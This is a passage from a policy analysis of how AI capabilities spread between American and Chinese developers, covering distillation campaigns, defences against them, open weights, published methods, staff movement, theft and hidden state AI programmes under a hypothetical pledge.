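The same article, citing a study from July 2026, reports that a small DeepSeek model rose from 14.6% to 45.8% on a popular mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples. It does not name the test or the model that DeepSeek started from. Neither score appears in DeepSeek's own results for its distilled models, so the table above is a more reliable guide to the effect of training on those examples.

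### How close a student gets to its teacher

In 2023, distillation from a chatbot's text looked unlikely to work. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) tested models trained to imitate ChatGPT. People who compared their answers with ChatGPT's rated the imitations highly because they had the same fluent, confident style. But the training did not make the models more accurate on factual questions, and it made some of them less accurate.

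That result no longer describes what distillation can do. Developers now start from much better general models and train them on long chains of reasoning that have been checked, whereas the 2023 imitators learned mostly from chat replies. Examples can teach a student model how to use mathematics it has already learned. A few thousand answers seem less likely to give it a large body of new facts. DeepSeek's smallest student model fits this pattern, scoring three times as high as GPT-4o in competition mathematics but well below it in graduate science.

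The amount of data developers need varies widely. According to *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), one group used 3.2 million solutions to 540,000 problems and won a prize at an AI mathematics olympiad. Another used 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, and its model beat o1-preview by up to 27% on competition problems.

The results of distillation depend heavily on how well the student model suits the teacher. In *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* (2025), 6,000 examples from an Alibaba reasoning model brought another Alibaba model of the same size to about the teacher's level in mathematics. The same examples made Meta's Llama models worse on every test but one. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that small students learn more from short, simple reasoning than from a strong teacher's long chains of reasoning.

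Distillation sometimes improves the student only a little. *Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models* (2026) used R1 to teach a 7-billion-weight model and tested both on 651 problems from a school competition. R1 solved 91.4% of them. The student's score rose from 64.7% to 69.4%, which closed less than a fifth of the gap. Training it five times as long produced a lower score, 67.6%.

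*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a controlled study by researchers mostly at Apple, explains some of these differences. The researchers trained students and teachers of between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights and fitted a formula that predicts a student's error from its size, the amount of text it is trained on and its teacher's error. A better teacher improves the student up to the point where the student can no longer imitate it, after which a still better teacher makes the student worse.

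Busbridge and colleagues also found that distillation beats ordinary training as long as the student's compute stays below a threshold, which rises with the student's size. With enough data and compute, ordinary training does just as well. A developer that would have to build a teacher for only one student does better to train the student the ordinary way. Their students learned from the teacher's full probabilities during general training, so the exact thresholds may not hold for a company that buys text from a rival. Even so, distillation still saves the most when someone else has already trained the teacher.

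A student can outperform its teacher, usually by a little. Some of Busbridge's students did, and in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* a student with 3 billion weights scored 64.5% to its teacher's 63.6%. In *DistiLLM-2* (2025), a student with 1.5 billion weights beat a previous-generation model with 7 billion weights on a hard mathematics test, but the larger model was not its teacher.

Surpassing the teacher by a wider margin takes more than distillation. DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning on its student models and expected that adding it would improve them substantially. It also thought that advances beyond human intelligence might still need stronger general models and more reinforcement learning. A developer with plenty of compute can therefore use distillation to reach roughly the teacher's level and then improve its model independently, while one that only distils will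 stay close behind the developer it copies.

### What American companies allege

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* summarises accusations that three American developers made in February 2026. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek's employees had written code to collect answers from OpenAI's models and had found ways around its access restrictions. Google reported attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini models.

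The most detailed figures came from Anthropic, which sells access to its Claude models outside China. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its reply. In June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba, in a case that SCSP reports involved almost 25,000 accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave counts for five companies.

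| Anthropic's disclosure | Developer | Period | Alleged exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
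| September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |
| September 2026 | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |

The September counts add up to about 190 million, which is consistent with The Economist's "more than 180m messages" in five months. The two Alibaba counts overlap in May and early June, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

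SCSP points out that nobody outside Anthropic has verified these numbers. Anthropic can see what an account does but has to infer who runs it from network addresses, payment details and similar traces. It also has a commercial interest in the matter and uses the alleged campaigns to argue for tighter chip controls.

Even if the counts are right, the number of exchanges can differ from the number of training examples. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, presented Claude's replies to those customers as coming from its Kimi models, and saved at least some for training. Anthropic believes Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. A single programming job can also take dozens of exchanges. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February are few compared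 with the 800,000 examples DeepSeek made with its own models, so they can hardly explain much of its progress.

In all the allegations, the distillers mainly wanted reasoning, programming and the use of software tools over many steps. The allegations also suggest that collecting answers takes little time. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Alibaba's traffic peaked at almost 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, it would have taken Alibaba under seven hours to collect as many exchanges as DeepSeek had examples. A follower with this kind of access would spend most of its catch-up time training and testing the student model.

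According to Anthropic, the developers reached Claude mostly through resellers that run large numbers of accounts under false identities. Some resellers also keep their customers' conversations and sell them. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on conversations it bought from resellers. So a developer can get a teacher model's answers without querying the model itself.

### What Chinese documents show, and the Chinese replies

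Some of the evidence comes from Chinese developers themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and The Straits Times published the findings in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A February 2026 paper, partly from the food-delivery company Meituan, describes using GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate several AI agents.

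These papers are better evidence than Anthropic's counts that Chinese developers train on American models' answers, because the researchers are describing their own work. They are weaker evidence of scale, since the Shanghai project used thousands of examples, not millions. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' answers to develop competing models, but the researchers published their work, which suggests that they saw nothing shameful in it.

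Chinese officials similarly defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July 2026, according to an American official who knew of the exchange. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment. Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for factories, though Reuters found no instruction to distil American models in the government documents it reviewed. Chinese developers have since asked the industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins.

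The Economist reports that many Chinese researchers also see little wrong in the practice, since American companies trained their own models on text they took from the internet without paying. That is a fair reply to the moral complaint, but it doesn't change how much the practice shortens a lead.

### Technical defences

Anthropic looks for accounts that belong to reseller networks and tries to link them to one organisation, so that it can ban them together. It trains classifiers, programs that sort requests, to recognise distillation attempts. It can also demand proof of identity. According to Just Security, such measures are unlikely to stop a determined company, because new accounts have replaced banned ones within hours.

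A second group of defences makes the answers less useful for training. Claude now gives customers a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, as o1 did from the start. Distillers have found ways to extract the full reasoning, and Anthropic has changed its systems to block some of these methods. Withholding the reasoning should slow distillers down, but *When Internalization Fails* (2026) suggests that they can still train effectively on what remains. It compared several shorter substitutes for a teacher's full reasoning. Students learned more from the text the teacher writes after reasoning, as part of its answer, than from summaries of the same length, and a company can't sell a model's answers without providing that text.

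According to The Economist, Anthropic claims its newest measures have cut the data distillers harvest by 90% to 99%, though it concedes the effect may not last. One measure is to charge for requests that Claude refuses as suspected distillation. The company may lose 5% to 7% of its revenue as a result, which suggests it takes the problem seriously.

The claimed cut is hard to assess. Anthropic can count only the distillation it recognises, so if a distiller learned to look like an ordinary customer, Anthropic's figures would show a drop even though the distillation had continued. Distillers can also switch to other models. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to collect hacking skills from its Fable model, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and the best model from another American company. One company's defences can therefore work while the follower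 keeps learning from other companies' models.

### How much of the short lag comes from distillation

The Economist puts Chinese models three to six months behind the best American ones. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, which would mean that distillation closes a little under half of it. The Economist doesn't explain how he reached this estimate, so it is an informed guess.

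Others disagree in both directions. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called distillation only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Benchmark scores can't settle this, because a student model's score doesn't show whether its developer copied or invented the method behind it.

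ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is a rare example of a company that reportedly chose not to use distillation. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that it would not use the technique to improve its models, according to the Chinese technology publication LatePost. He thought distillation could keep narrowing the gap with the leaders but would make it difficult to overtake them, and he acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result of his decision. His admission supports the view that distillation matters, since he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm from his own choice. How much it matters is unclear, because the report gives no measure of how far ByteDance has slipped. ByteDance also has other income, so it can get by with worse models for a while, which some of its rivals cannot.

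Anthropic's defences may provide a better test. If they have stopped distillers from collecting most of the answers they used to get, and other American companies do the same, Khan's estimate implies that the gap between American and Chinese models should grow by several months as new Chinese models come out. If the gap doesn't grow, either distillation contributed less than he thinks or the distillers have found another way to get answers.

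### A teacher out of reach

Distillation works only if the student's developer can question the teacher or get its answers some other way. Anthropic's September report covers campaigns against the models it sells to the public. Anthropic had seen no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public cannot use. It may have missed some, but a distiller needs at least thousands of answers, and these would be hard to collect unnoticed from a model with a few known users.

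A hidden programme would restrict access much more tightly. The complier could not open an account or pay a reseller, and it might not know that there was anything to copy. Khan's estimate suggests that for a follower that now relies on distillation, losing it alone could nearly double the usual lag of three to six months.

Part of the hidden model's ability might still reach the complier if the cheater used that model to write training examples for a model on public sale. The public model would gain some of the ability, and the complier could then distil the public model. The cheater can prevent this by keeping the hidden model's output inside the programme, but its commercial products would be weaker as a result.

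## Open weights, published methods, departing staff and theft

A follower that can't query a rival's model can still learn from the rival in other ways. The rival may release its weights or publish its methods, its engineers may change jobs, and thieves may steal what it keeps secret. Some of these channels provide a working model, while others provide only knowledge of how to build one.

Companies had trouble keeping secrets long before AI. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield used data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new one worked within about a year. These figures measure only how long the information took to leak, and a rival that had it might still need years to make the product. The lags of two to eight months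 in AI are shorter, even though they include the time that followers took to build a competing model.

### Open weights

An open-weight release gives followers the finished model, which they can use and modify without the developer's help. Nine days after DeepSeek released R1, Microsoft was offering the model to its cloud customers. Within a month, the American search company Perplexity had released R1 1776, a version it had retrained to answer questions that the original avoided because of Chinese censorship.

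Chinese developers have also built on American weights. DeepSeek, for example, based some of its small R1 models on Meta's Llama. In June 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence work that they had made by training an early Llama model on about 100,000 military dialogues. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta could do little about people who already had the weights.

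By 2026 American companies were building products on Chinese models too. Cursor, which makes programming software, acknowledged in March that its Composer 2 model started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor said the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the finished model's compute, and its own training for the rest. In July, Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that several prominent American developers had recently launched products on Chinese open models.

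A model's weights reveal its architecture but not how to make the next model. DeepSeek didn't release R1's training data or training code, and within days Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a project called Open-R1 to reconstruct both. A company that relies on downloaded models and never learns to train a strong general model must wait for someone else's next release.

The Chinese government may start to restrict this channel. In October 2026 it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export-control list, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The draft would restrict exports of the weights, source code and other core technology of models that rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage. It would also cover models with at least 2 trillion parameters (weights), a size Kimi K3 has already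 reached, if their developers trained them on "important data". Chinese regulators define this broadly as information whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public order.

The rules would exempt open-source technology that is already public, and exports involving open-source AI could get automatic licences. They would therefore affect private transfers more than free releases, at least at first. But they would give Beijing a legal way to stop a Chinese company from giving a model away, which would be useful to a government that had decided to secretly break an AI pledge.

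### Published methods

A method spreads as soon as people read about it, but applying it takes more work. Arbel and Tokson give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google published it in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018 and GPT-3, the first to attract wide attention, in 2020.

DeepSeek's paper on R1 spread faster. Within days, Jiayi Pan and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley reproduced its central result on a small scale, using less than $30 of compute. They trained a general model with 3 billion weights on puzzles that involved combining given numbers to reach a target. A program checked its answers, and from that feedback alone the model learned to test and revise its attempts.

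In a larger reproduction, researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University started from the same 32-billion-weight Alibaba model that DeepSeek had trained to 47% on the AIME mathematics competition with reinforcement learning. Their first attempt with the published method reached only 30%, and they suspected that DeepSeek's paper had omitted important details. After changing the training procedure in several places, they reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek. They published their code and data under the name DAPO in March 2025, eight weeks after R1 came out.

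The missing details therefore delay a skilled team with plenty of chips by weeks. A weaker team might have stopped at 30% without knowing whether the method or its own work was at fault. The leaders study such papers too. Arbel and Tokson mention reports that Meta set up "war rooms" of engineers to work out DeepSeek's techniques.

Better methods also reduce the compute that a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If that compute halves every h months, a level that once took C₀ takes, after t months:

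C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) used more than 200 results published between 2012 and 2023 to produce a central estimate for h of 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. A December 2025 analysis by Aaron Scher found much shorter times. Scher is on the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI. He took several scores on the Artificial Analysis index and measured how fast the minimum training compute used to reach each one fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted towards the scores he considered most informative was about 60-fold.

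The last column below shows how long the compute needed for a fixed level of capability would take to fall to a tenth.

| Estimate | Halving time | Fall in one year | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 14 months | 1.8-fold | 47 months |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 8 months | 2.8-fold | 27 months |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5 months | 5.3-fold | 17 months |
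| MIRI, median | 3 months | 16-fold | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 2 months | 60-fold | 7 months |

So a complier with a tenth of the compute a cheater used for one training run might match the result after seven months or after almost four years, if it had access to all the new methods. Scher called his work a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes.

The two studies also measured different things. Ho and colleagues looked at how well models predict text after general training, while Scher counted every way of raising a model's score, including reinforcement learning and distillation from larger models. Scher's figures are therefore a better guide for a follower that can query a stronger model, and Ho and colleagues' figures are a better guide for one that cannot.

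Small developers may also benefit less than either study implies. The estimates of Ho and colleagues imply a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain using small experiments and a survey of other work. Most of the rest came from methods that save more compute as training runs grow, above all the transformer. A complier with few chips might therefore gain little from such a method, even if it read about it on the day of publication.

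### Departing staff

Engineers know things that nobody writes down, such as which experiments failed or what to do when a training run goes wrong. This knowledge spreads when they move. In CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an analyst at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, argues that visa limits and security reviews mostly stop this "tacit layer" from moving. Elite researchers and founders may still find ways to cross borders, but students and mid-career engineers have more trouble.

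Anthropic is an example of how much knowledge a departing group can take with it. Its founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and had trained a first version of Claude by the summer of 2022. In those roughly eighteen months they also had to raise money, hire staff and obtain compute, so transferring their knowledge probably took little of that time.

Some people have moved directly from leading American laboratories to Chinese ones. Wu Yonghui left Google in early 2025 to run ByteDance's research on general models, and Yao Shunyu, who had worked on AI agents at OpenAI, became Tencent's chief AI scientist that December. DeepSeek seems to have depended much less on such hires. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, traced the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's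 first five papers. They found affiliations for 201 authors:

- 111 had studied and worked only at Chinese institutions.
- 49 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year.
- 15 were affiliated with an American institution in 2025.

Zegart and Johnston describe the training of researchers who studied in the United States and then returned to China as a one-way transfer of knowledge to China. That is true of general research skills. But these researchers trained largely at universities, and a year at a California university would not have taught anyone how OpenAI built o1. The numbers better support the study's other conclusion, that China can now train researchers of this quality at home.

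The data come from a catalogue of research papers, which can mix up people who share a name. They list a children's hospital in Boston and a drug company among the authors' employers in 2025, and they show DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving back and forth between China and the United States, although public accounts place his career in China. These mistakes mostly add foreign experience that an author never had, so correcting them would probably strengthen this conclusion.

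In June 2026 the Hoover Institution extended the study to seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Among authors who had moved between countries, 70% ended up in China, and those who had spent longer in the United States were no more likely to stay there. The 31 researchers who contributed to all of the first five papers also appear on the next two. That suggests DeepSeek's most experienced people have mostly stayed, though an author may leave before a paper comes out.

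*China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States had dropped 89% since 2017, with an 80% drop in the latest year alone. The figures come from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics. If both are right, the number had fallen by less than half before the latest year. More scholars were still arriving than leaving.

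EdexLive's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* describes a study by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, that gives a different impression. The study used papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to see where researchers had studied and where they worked. For every 30 Chinese AI researchers working in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had moved from the United States to China, and the share of Chinese researchers who worked in the United States had risen in three years. Both studies can be right, because Carnegie describes where people already are, which reflects choices they made years ago, while the AI Index counts new arrivals.

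If the United States cheated, its laboratories would thus employ many people with family, friends and former classmates in China, and some of these employees might one day go back. If China cheated, far fewer of its laboratories' employees would have such ties to the United States, and Beijing has been making it harder for them to leave the country.

In 2025 Chinese officials reportedly told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. By May 2026 some top AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval for any trip abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. China had long applied such rules to nuclear scientists and state-company executives. Researchers are less likely to stay abroad if their families can't join them, and in September China extended the requirement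 to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*.

A wider rule also took effect on 15 September. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that the Chinese government can ban people from leaving the country if they endanger "industrial or technological security" or break the rules on exporting technology. Analysts told AFP that the wording was vague enough to cover many people.

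Some AI founders still leave China. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* describes founders who quietly move to Singapore or start their companies there, often because they want American investment. Beijing was alarmed when Manus, a Chinese AI company that had moved to Singapore, sold itself to Meta for $2 billion. The Chinese government made the companies undo the deal and temporarily barred Manus's founders from leaving China. These measures can't take back what Meta's engineers had already learned from Manus's staff, but they can discourage other founders from trying the same thing.

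### Theft from an AI company

Thieves can take either methods or weights, and the best-documented AI case involves methods. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the systems that run its AI supercomputers. According to the indictment, he copied text from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his personal account. Google didn't immediately detect this, and he continued for almost a year from May 2022.

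The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that the engineer stole more than 2,000 pages of confidential information containing trade secrets. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) instead gives a figure of about 14,000 pages, only 105 of which contained trade secrets. The files described Google's own AI chips, its network hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. Prosecutors did not list model weights among the stolen material.

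While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. Zhisuan said in a company document that it had experience with Google's computing platform and would "just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. While Ding was in China promoting the company, an intern used Ding's Google badge to make it look as if he was in the office.

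A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the ruling (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison on the trade-secret counts. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

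It is unclear what China gained. The defence argued that nobody had shown any commercial use of the files. The convictions establish that Ding took the secrets, but not that anyone used them to build a supercomputer. If a disorganised amateur could keep copying files for a year at one of the world's most technically capable companies, a trained spy could probably do better.

Weights would be worth more to a thief and quicker to copy. R1's weights take up about 700 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about an hour and a half. In February 2023, Meta released the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers only, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public forum.

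### Theft from a secret state programme

Google's systems were open to thousands of its employees. Soviet intelligence penetrated the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, even though the project was a military secret with guarded sites, censored mail and strict rules about who could know what.

The secrecy around the American atomic bomb project helped give it away. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a weapon and wrote to Stalin. The most valuable Soviet source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, which the Americans first tested on 16 July. Moscow therefore had the design before anyone knew that it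 worked.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the American test. It was nearly a copy of the American design, which Soviet leaders preferred because they knew it worked. Even with the information from Fuchs, the Soviet Union had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium, which took most of those four years. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information, which would mean that espionage saved two or three years at most.

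The Soviet Union also learned from public information. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, which explained in general terms how the US bomb project had made its materials, and Soviet scientists had it translated. The destruction of Hiroshima that month had already shown that the bomb worked, much as o1 later showed that reasoning models worked. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin gave the Soviet project top priority, which the spies' reports had not persuaded him to do earlier.

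Stolen AI methods are like Fuchs's description of the bomb, because the thief still has to build the machines and train the model. A thief who steals the weights can use them as soon as it has enough chips to run them, which is more like stealing a finished bomb. The four-year Soviet delay is therefore a poor guide to how long a state would stay ahead after its weights were stolen.

The Americans also took years to find out what they had lost. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, five months after the Soviet test. A cheater might likewise keep counting on a lead it has already lost.

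### Consent, carelessness or neither

Open-weight releases and published research are the easiest channels for a leader to close, because its government can order both to stop. Earlier papers remain available, however, and rivals can infer secret work from a sudden silence, as the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov did in 1942 when he noticed that fission papers had stopped appearing in Western journals.

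Staff can leave the country without their government's consent unless it has introduced exit permits, as China has. The US government has far less legal power to keep a researcher in the country. California, where most of the leading laboratories are, doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. The US government would therefore have to rely on secrecy agreements, vetting and good pay.

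Theft usually depends on some carelessness by the victim, but sometimes very little. Google overlooked one employee's uploads for months. The Manhattan Project was much stricter, but it mistakenly trusted a physicist whom the British had already cleared. A state can make theft slower and riskier, but it can't be sure that it has prevented it.

Research outside the leader's control is the only channel that doesn't depend on the leader's consent or carelessness. Laboratories in the complying state and in third countries can keep finding cheaper ways to reach a given capability. Channels that are harder for the leader to close generally leave the follower more work. Outside research is the hardest to close and leaves the most work, while open weights are the easiest to close and leave the least. Theft of weights is the exception, because it can deliver a finished model without the leader's permission.

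## What secrecy and computing power keep from spreading

A state that kept the pledge and tried to match a violator's hidden model would lack most of the help that has kept lags behind public models to between two and eight months. Even if it obtained the hidden model, it might not have enough chips to use it on the same scale as the violator.

### Which channels stay open

| Channel | Model on public sale | Withheld model | Hidden model |
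|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Open to anyone who can get accounts | Nearly closed, because the developer knows its few users | Closed, unless the model's output reaches a public model |
| Open weights | Open if the developer releases them | Closed | Closed |
| Published methods | Partly open | Partly open | Closed |
| News that the result is possible | Open | Open | Closed, unless something leaks |
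| Departing staff | Open | Open | Narrower |
| Theft | Open | Open | Harder, because the thief must first find the programme |
| Independent research | Open, with a known target | Open, with a known target | Open, but without a target and slowed by the pledge |

Leading American developers have stopped publishing most of their methods. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but gave almost no details about those of GPT-4 in 2023. They think better training methods now spread mainly when employees change companies, and otherwise through leaks and independent discovery. American laboratories could therefore join a secret programme without publishing much less than they already do. DeepSeek publishes far more, so outsiders would notice if it suddenly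 stopped.

A hidden programme also needs staff who will accept the secrecy. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, expects that many researchers would quit if their government isolated them on a military base and banned phones. Everyone who quit would know about the breach. Looser rules would keep more staff but let more information out.

Of the ways capabilities spread, independent research is the one a cheater can do least to stop, but the pledge limits how much a complying state can use it. Heim and Pilz argue in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that capabilities spread even when leaders keep their models to themselves, because training keeps getting cheaper. That is true if other developers keep training better models. A complying state might soon be able to afford a model like the cheater's, but it has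 promised not to train one.

The complier's laboratories also cannot properly test new methods if they must stay below an agreed limit on computing power. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, use the term "compute-dependent" for methods, like the transformer, that help much more in large training runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's gain at 10 to 50 times at large scale. At smaller scales, some compute-dependent methods brought little benefit or made models worse. A complier that tried such a method in a small experiment might reasonably discard it, even if a defector had brought it from the hidden programme.

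A state that secretly breaks the pledge can still read whatever the complying state's researchers publish. Its programme benefits from both its own secret discoveries and published research, while the complying state has only the published research.

Some authors doubt that a state could hide such a programme. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call secrecy "likely impossible" for a project to build superintelligence, because of the scale it would need. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) think rivals can probably see a good deal as long as frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, though they warn that this could change. A large data centre is hard to hide, but a satellite photograph doesn't show what the chips inside are training, and both countries have many large data centres with ordinary customers. The complier could therefore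 know about a data centre and still not know which model is being trained there.

### The choice between hiding and deploying

Once a cheater has a better model, it must decide who may use it. Wide deployment would bring the cheater money and give it influence over countries that came to depend on the model, but would also expose the breach and let the complier start distilling the model. If the cheater lets only a few trusted people use the model, it keeps its lead longer but gives up most of the money and influence.

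*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, offers a way to think about that sacrifice. It models two competing economies and tracks the gaps between them in AI technology, deployment and hardware. Across thousands of simulations with different assumptions, the leader's advantage sometimes fades as technology spreads and sometimes grows until the follower can't catch up. It can grow because advanced AI speeds up AI research, and because a developer that deploys its AI learns how to improve it and earns money for more hardware.

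A hidden programme gives up nearly all the growth that comes from deployment but can still use its AI for AI research. This is bad for the state keeping the pledge, because Sytsma finds that followers can delay or prevent a lead built on deployment but can do little about one driven by AI research once it is under way. Intervention also works best while the gap is small, which is when that state is least likely to have noticed the breach. Sytsma's model assumes AI that can fully replace human workers and that its owner can deploy reliably, so it describes a possible future better than it describes the systems of 2026.

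People still dispute whether any AI lead could be decisive. Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI improves military power gradually, other states can run their own projects and stay roughly level. Their argument depends on the other states having such projects, but a state that complies with the pledge has promised to hold its own back.

The cheater could also hide a model for a year, use it to develop a successor, and then put the older model on sale. Followers could start to distil and imitate the older model only once it was on sale.

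### What a hidden model is still good for

Hacking is a good use for a hidden model, because a small group can do it and the victim may never learn whether a person or a machine found the way in. A cheater could also save software flaws for later use, but they would lose value over time as the complier used its permitted models to find and fix some of the same flaws in its own systems.

Secrecy removes much of the model's defensive value. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the owners of the best models could use them to find weaknesses before anyone with a weaker model can exploit them. A cheater could do this for its own military networks. But if it fixed software used worldwide, the complier would get the same fixes and might wonder how the cheater had found so many faults at once.

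A state could also use a hidden model for military planning, such as comparing war plans, reading intercepted messages or working out how to supply an army. A small staff could do this without attracting attention. But officers who don't know the model exists can't practise with it, and the staff can't easily test its advice in a large exercise while keeping it secret. The model therefore seems more likely to improve the state's plans than to make its armed forces faster.

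AI research needs the least contact with outsiders. Copies of an AI model could write code, design experiments and check results inside the same data centre that trained it. How much this would help depends on the number of chips available. The AI Futures Project estimates that if AI multiplied the number of researchers by a thousand, and each AI researcher were as good as the best humans, progress would be only 25 times as fast, because there would not be enough chips to test all their ideas. The estimate comes from a model of research that nobody has been able to test at that extreme. If it is roughly right, a small hidden programme would gain much less than a large one. The small programme would also have to divide its chips between running AI researchers and training the next model.

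### The withheld models of 2026

The closest evidence on how fast rivals can match a hidden model comes from withheld models. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that one such model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, was the first to complete the institute's simulated network attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded at the same rate.

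OpenAI had no time to copy Mythos Preview. It released GPT-5.5 in April, so it must have done most of the training before the institute published its result on Anthropic's model. The two companies were almost certainly approaching the same ability independently. Their models may not have been equally capable, because 3 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

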